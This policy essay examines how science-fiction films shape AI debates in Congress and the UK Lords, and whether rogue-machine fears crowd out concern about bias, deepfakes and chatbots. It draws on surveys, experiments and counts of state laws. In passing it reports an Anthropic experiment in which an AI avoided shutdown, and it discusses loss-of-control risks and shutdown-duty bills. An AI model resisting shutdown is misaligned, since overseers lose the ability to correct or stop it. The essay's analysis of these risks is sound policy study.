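| Speaker | Date | Film or idea | Use | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pete Olson | October 2017 | *2001* | Foil | Radio interview |
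| John Delaney | October 2017 | *Terminator*; armed drones | Foil, with an argument about intervention | Radio interview |
| John Shanahan | 12 March 2019 | Skynet; autonomous weapons | Foil | Official Senate transcript |
| Jay Obernolte | 2023–2024 | Evil robots; *Terminator* | Foil | Interviews and a speech |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi | 25 June 2025 | *The Matrix*; a rogue AI army | Illustration, meant literally | Official House transcript |
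| Marjorie Taylor Greene | June 2025 | Skynet | Shorthand | Public dispute over state laws |
| Nicol Turner Lee, Brookings | 17 September 2025 | *The Jetsons*; robots "bossing us around" | Nostalgia, then a mild foil | Official House transcript |
| Eric Burlison | 16 April 2026 | *Star Trek* | Praise | Press report |

The examples in the table come from two complete House transcripts from 2025, the questioning at one Senate hearing in 2019, and interviews and press reports. Congress held many other hearings on AI between 2023 and 2026, so the table is not a full count, and someone may have mentioned a film that it omits.

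In the two complete transcripts, the words "Terminator", "Skynet", "HAL", "sentient", "self-aware", "kill switch" and "unplug" do not appear in connection with AI. "Matrix" appears only in Krishnamoorthi's opening statement. A wider search for these words would miss some film references, because a transcript doesn't describe what a video shows. If Krishnamoorthi had played his clip without naming the film, a search for "Matrix" would not have found it.

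A machine uprising is the most common film idea in these cases. It appears in five of the eight rows, though three of the five speakers raised it to play it down. The off-switch rarely comes up as a film idea. Olson named *2001* but did not mention the scene in which Bowman disconnects HAL, and the select committee's example of an AI avoiding shutdown came from Anthropic's experiment rather than a film. When Senators Kennedy and Paul argued over a kill switch in September 2026, the press account quoted neither of them naming a film.

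No speaker in the table clearly used a film to describe an AI hiding in the network. Mace came close, without citing a film, when she imagined AI that could hack "every system, every grid everywhere all at the same time". No speaker made a serious argument about a resentful machine. Obernolte mentioned evil robots, but only to say that they weren't the danger.

Fiction can also influence a hearing without anybody naming it. In September 2025 Burlison read out a passage by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. Burlison ended with Good's claim that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He left out the rest of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good then remarked that people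 seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that it was sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously. A few years later Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*.

### Stories that came from industry

Films are only one source of the ideas about AI that lawmakers bring to hearings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses and covered journalism, election deepfakes, general rules for AI and the views of industry insiders. Leach grouped the witnesses by the interests they represented, then coded passages of about three lines each to find recurring beliefs.

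In the three most prominent themes, speakers expected enormous benefits from AI, treated its development as inevitable, and presented American companies as defenders of national values against China. Leach attributes all three mainly to the technology industry and argues that senators adopted them. The study does not discuss films.

The clearest example of a lost qualification concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer and stopping climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". He left out Altman's qualification, much as Clark's disappeared when Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes.

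The belief that AI development is inevitable matters more for safety. Blumenthal told the second hearing that he didn't expect a pause in development, although he knew some experts had called for one. If a senator thinks nobody can slow AI down, proposals to do so look like a waste of time. *Terminator 3*, in which the heroes learn they could never have prevented the war, might encourage the same fatalism, but the usual image in these hearings was a genie that nobody could put back in its bottle.

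The genie metaphor is also a problem for Leach's account of who influenced whom. William Dally of the chip-maker NVIDIA told the third hearing that the genie was out of the bottle, and Leach quotes Senator Cory Booker using "the same metaphor". But Booker had used it at the first hearing, before Dally testified. Booker may have picked it up from someone else in the industry, or it may be a cliché that both men knew.

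The study has other limits. In one passage it lists ten of sixteen participants as coming from industry, which doesn't match its total of 21 witnesses. One of its most striking claims about benefits, that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, an academic who has warned for years about loss of control. Leach also didn't code a comparison group, such as hearings with few company witnesses. The study shows that senators and companies talked about AI in similar ways and that companies had many chances to set the terms of the discussion, but it can't show how much the senators had already absorbed from newspapers, colleagues or films.

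### The United Kingdom

A committee of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the UK Parliament, discussed how films portray AI in its April 2018 report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The committee found that AI in popular culture was very far from the more complicated and mundane reality. AI researchers had complained to it that Hollywood and sensational reporting gave the public too negative a view of AI and drew attention to remote threats, such as superintelligence, and away from nearer ones.

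This is Obernolte's argument, but the Lords drew a more cautious conclusion from it. They wanted the government to build public trust and explain the risks, but didn't think it should interfere in how journalists covered AI or promote an entirely positive view. They were right to be careful, because the researchers who complained stood to gain from a better reputation for their field, and superintelligence looks much closer now than it did in 2018.

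A second Lords committee examined AI in weapons, the subject most likely to prompt mentions of *Terminator*. Its report, *Proceed with Caution* (December 2023), concentrated on how to keep humans in control. The committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Such a ban would go further than the American texts on nuclear launches, most of which keep the decision with humans but do not prohibit AI in the warning systems that inform it.

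Peers have since debated superintelligence, including whether the government should seek an international moratorium on building it. Eight years earlier the subject came up as a complaint about Hollywood, and now ministers have to answer questions about it. The British and American records are hard to compare, however, because committee staff draft and edit a Lords report, while a congressional transcript records what members say aloud. A fair comparison of how often politicians name films would need to use spoken debates in Westminster and spoken hearings in Washington.

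## Whether film-like fears crowd out other AI risks

Some critics think film-like fears do damage even when they don't make it into a bill, because stories of rogue machines draw attention and law away from harms that are more likely or already happening, such as biased hiring software, fake sexual images and lost jobs. In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses, the editors of *Nature* similarly wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

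The editors were complaining about public warnings, not films, but other critics connect the two. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* traced the dominant stories about AI to science fiction. The study also reports a worry that stories about superintelligence may distract people from more pressing issues.

For the charge to hold against films, three things have to be true:

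1. Fiction changes what people believe about AI.
2. Those beliefs displace concern about other harms.
3. The loss of concern changes what legislatures enact.

### What fiction does to beliefs

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested whether science fiction affects opinions about autonomous weapons. They published the results in 2018 and summarised them for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so the first half were thinking about films when they gave their views. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected opinions.

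Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had watched a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and the reminder increased opposition only among the keenest fans. The result for the label matches an earlier poll by Carpenter, in which support for a campaign against the weapons didn't depend on whether its name contained "killer robots".

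The researchers could control the order of the questions but not what people had watched over the years, so fans may have been warier of such weapons to begin with. The result is also fragile because it depends on a small part of a sample of 1,000. Few respondents gave science fiction as a reason for their fears, though people don't always know where their fears come from.

A reminder of a film also has a much weaker effect than the film itself. The psychologist Markus Appel and colleagues showed one group a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and another group a different film. The robot film gave viewers a clearer understanding of humanoids, so a film can make a strange technology easier to understand without necessarily making it more frightening.

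Surveys show which stories people know. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom on eight common ideas about AI, five of which appear below.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
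| Strengthen military power | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Become better company than people | 20% | 51% | 18% |

The idea closest to a machine uprising was well known and worried many people, but the prospect of machines replacing them was better known and worried slightly more. AI as better company than people caused just as much concern, although only a fifth of respondents had heard of it. People evidently don't need a familiar story to find something worrying. (The comparison is loose, because the survey's wording for replacement also covered relationships.)

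When 622 respondents described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned fiction. The survey can't show how many of the others got their ideas from films.

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest to study how people use these stories, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had also mentioned it.

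The students drew on films to imagine a terrible future but mostly didn't expect it to happen. They thought the stories exaggerated real problems, and typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so one-sided. Students in the later group had used AI themselves, relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, jobs and fairness. The interviews suggest that films can shape how people imagine AI without changing what they expect to happen, though the students were a small group of young, educated people, so the numbers don't represent the public.

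Films can also crowd out concern about the risks they depict, an effect the usual criticism leaves out. Vicsek and Pinter note that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot. Someone who thinks of loss of control as "*Terminator*, in 200 years" has less reason to ask what an AI agent can access today.

Drezner says in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that experts use films too because people judge new dangers by the examples that come to mind, and history has few examples of a technology threatening everyone. If that is right, discouraging references to films wouldn't give people a better comparison.

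### Whether one worry displaces another

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

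The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The earlier figures for capability come from the first experiment, and those for likelihood and impact come from the second.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
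| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If fear of catastrophe displaced other worries, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. The only negative one is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. The researchers had registered 69 predictions across the three experiments, and even if all of them were false, about three would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. After a correction for this, only the top row and the +0.18 remain significant. The drop narrowly missed the threshold, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. People in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

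Clearer Thinking surveyed people about 16 AI worries, from job losses to plagiarism, and found that a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. People who worry about one AI problem tend to worry about the others as well, which suggests that film-like fears may rarely crowd out other concerns.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or misinformation, but weaker evidence about films. Five headlines take a minute or two to read, whereas a film lasts two hours and people may remember it for decades. The experiments also didn't test whether the effects lasted.

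People can rate every AI risk as serious, but a legislature has limited time to divide among them. Suppose a committee has 100 hours for AI and plans to spend 10 on rogue systems and 90 on fraud, discrimination and jobs. After a frightening hearing, it changes the split to 30 and 70. Every member could still rate discrimination 9 out of 10, as before, even though fraud, discrimination and jobs have together lost 20 hours. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. A better test would be to have legislative staff divide a fixed budget among risks after watching either a rogue-AI film or an unrelated one.

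Other evidence suggests that existential risk doesn't dominate attention to AI risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risks made up about 3.5 per cent of the AI harms it recorded in news coverage. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern.

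*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzed the distraction argument premise by premise and found it largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms had held steady or grown while talk of existential risk increased. But attention to immediate harms might have grown more without that talk, and nobody knows how much bias or job losses would have been discussed without the extinction warnings of 2023.

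### What legislatures looked at and what they enacted

Reports from American state committees on AI are the closest thing to a legislator's agenda. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared all 18 reports they could find with a catalogue of risks drawn from 65 research documents. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61 per cent of the reports and misinformation in 44 per cent, close to the shares in the research. No report discussed AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human values, which 48 per cent of the research documents covered. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 13 per cent of the reports and 57 per cent of the research documents.

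These state committee reports left out the film-like risk, which is nearly the opposite of what the charge predicts. Comparing them with the research documents is somewhat unfair, since those documents exist to list risks and a state committee may have set out to improve local services. But the committees also discussed benefits in more depth than risks, and for agriculture they named several benefits and no risks. If anything took time away from present harms, it was more likely enthusiasm about AI than film-like fears.

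The laws themselves show a similar pattern.

| Subject | Resembles a film idea? | What happened, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | No | 67 state laws in 2025; a federal law on sexual images |
| Companion chatbots | No | Laws in California and New York in 2025; 14 more by July 2026 |
| Health insurers' use of AI | No | At least six state laws in the first half of 2026 |
| Safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers | Partly | California and New York in 2025; Illinois in 2026 |
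| A duty to be able to shut a model down | Yes | Vetoed in California in 2024; stalled in Congress in 2026 |
| Broad rules on algorithmic discrimination | No | Colorado's 2024 law cut back in 2026; little progress elsewhere |

The deepfake count comes from MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 bans publishing sexually explicit images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove these images within 48 hours of a request, according to Built In (2026).

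*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), the source of most of the 2026 figures, counts 109 new state AI laws by 1 July. Legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners. The laws that passed mostly require warnings that the chatbot isn't human and measures to deal with self-harm and sexual content involving minors. Few people in the British survey had heard stories about AI as a substitute for human company, yet a few years later American states were legislating on it faster than on anything like an AI uprising.

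Laws on frontier AI moved more slowly. In *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, counts Illinois's SB 315 as the third such state law. The Illinois law adds yearly outside audits from 2028, and OpenAI endorsed it after opposing similar efforts.

The critics' strongest example is algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people unfairly because of race, sex or a similar characteristic. Researchers had documented this harm for years, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against it in 2026. But film-like fears are a poor explanation for that collapse, because the bill that most resembled a film idea also failed.

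The failed measures were all broad and expensive to comply with. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) found that bills covering AI across the whole economy had become rare, while bills on particular harms were multiplying. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* describes a shift in 2025 from duties such as impact assessments towards transparency. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found that only 26 of 136 new laws placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Requiring every employer to test its hiring software is expensive for many firms, and requiring a developer to guarantee a shutdown is expensive for a few powerful ones, while publishing a safety plan costs much less.

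Federal pressure probably mattered too. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", but named child safety among the subjects that states should still be able to regulate. Brennen thinks this may have steered legislators towards chatbots, though the subject was already popular.

Companies also influence how lawmakers understand a problem. Leach cites research by the legal scholar Ari Waldman on more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020. At every hearing, industry executives presented privacy as a matter of users' choice and control, which let companies support privacy without collecting less data. This framing explains weak privacy law more directly than fear of robots does.

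Some AI harms may also get more attention from legislators because people can testify about them. A parent can show legislators what a chatbot wrote to a child, and the target of a deepfake can describe what happened, but a job applicant whom software has rejected unfairly usually doesn't know it. This would explain why bills on deepfakes and chatbots fared better than bills on discrimination, even if films had no influence.

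A count of laws is limited evidence because one bill on frontier AI can take up more of a legislature's time than a dozen short ones on deepfakes, and the count leaves out bills that members never wrote. A record of hearing hours, staff time and research grants would be more informative.

### Correcting for fiction, or embracing it

Opponents of regulation have used the charge that film-like fears distract from other AI risks to question proposed restrictions. One legal argument draws on social-science research to claim that decades of murderous robots on screen have taught audiences to see AI negatively. On this view, policymakers should allow for this distortion before they pause work on advanced AI or require licences to build it. A pause could be hard to lift because people tend to favour existing arrangements, and licences could protect established companies from competition or slow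 innovation.

A Fox News opinion piece goes further and argues that fictional AI should be kept out of policy debates altogether. Its main example is the 2023 executive order that followed Biden's viewing of *Dead Reckoning*, but the film came too late to have prompted work on the order. It also accuses Senator Richard Blumenthal of confusing fiction with fact because he told a 2023 hearing that the future "is not science fiction or fantasy" but "here and now". Blumenthal was contrasting the problem with science fiction to argue that it was real, as other members of Congress have done.

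The warnings about pauses and licences have some basis, because some rules do outlast the reasons for them. But the preference for existing arrangements that keeps such rules in place also makes new ones hard to introduce. A licensing system for advanced AI would have the same benefits and drawbacks if nobody had ever seen *Terminator*, so a proposal is not wrong just because a film made it popular.

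Allowing for the distortion is also hard, since policymakers would need to know its size and direction. Young and Carpenter found no clear effect on the general public. Some of the Budapest students became more relaxed about AI because of films, and many thought the danger was at least a century away. An official who assumed that the public was too frightened and discounted its concerns could make the distortion worse. In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode (2024) surveyed people in four countries and found distinctive stories in India and Japan, but respondents mostly supported regulating AI weapons, so Hollywood is unlikely to be the only reason people want rules.

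skluug takes the opposite position, that *Terminator*'s core worry is the one AI safety researchers hold. The essay reduces it to two statements, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals. It adds that the film, if anything, understates the danger. Skynet never does anything especially clever, and people fight it on fairly equal terms, which they couldn't expect against an AI far more intelligent than they are.

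This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses loss of control as a film plot, and the break-ins of 2026 have strengthened it. But the two statements don't show how likely a catastrophe is, how it compares with other risks, or what a legislature should require, such as whether incident reports should be due in three days or fifteen. The resemblance is a reason to take the subject seriously, but it doesn't help the committee decide how to divide its 100 hours.

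### What films seldom show

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses loss of control alongside several less cinematic risks. People misuse AI for fraud, cyberattacks and possibly weapons. AI systems make ordinary mistakes, such as giving false information or writing faulty code. Workers and institutions may also become too dependent on AI.

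Films don't ignore these risks completely. *R.U.R.* describes growing dependence, and one Budapest student mentioned *WALL-E* (2008) while imagining people with nothing useful left to do. But dependence builds over years and has no villain. An unreliable system may harm thousands of people slightly without producing a dramatic scene.

Experts' priorities only partly match those of films. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who could each choose the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8 per cent of specialists, concentration of power by 23.5 per cent, and disinformation by 22.1 per cent. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality were each chosen by 21.6 per cent. No risk came close to a majority,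 so a legislature that put all its effort into one of them, whether film-like or not, would ignore most of what worries specialists.

Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth when specialists in the subject rated severity. The study suggests that people may choose differently outside their own field, or that the severity scale missed something. Such a scale could easily miss dependence, because each instance does little damage.

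Legislators often don't have to choose between these risks. The secure logs, access limits and incident reports that would have helped with the 2026 break-ins would also help against criminals and ordinary mistakes, as long as the duty to report doesn't depend on what the system intended.

Other harms need their own rules. Somebody has to compare hiring software's results to find out whether it rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, because a shutdown drill or secure log won't reveal this. Applicants also need a way to challenge the results. Judging by the state committees' reports, legislatures should examine AI agents that pursue unintended goals, which all 18 reports left out. They should also give discrimination and dependence a fixed place on the agenda, because the people harmed in these ways are the least likely to know that they have something to testify about.
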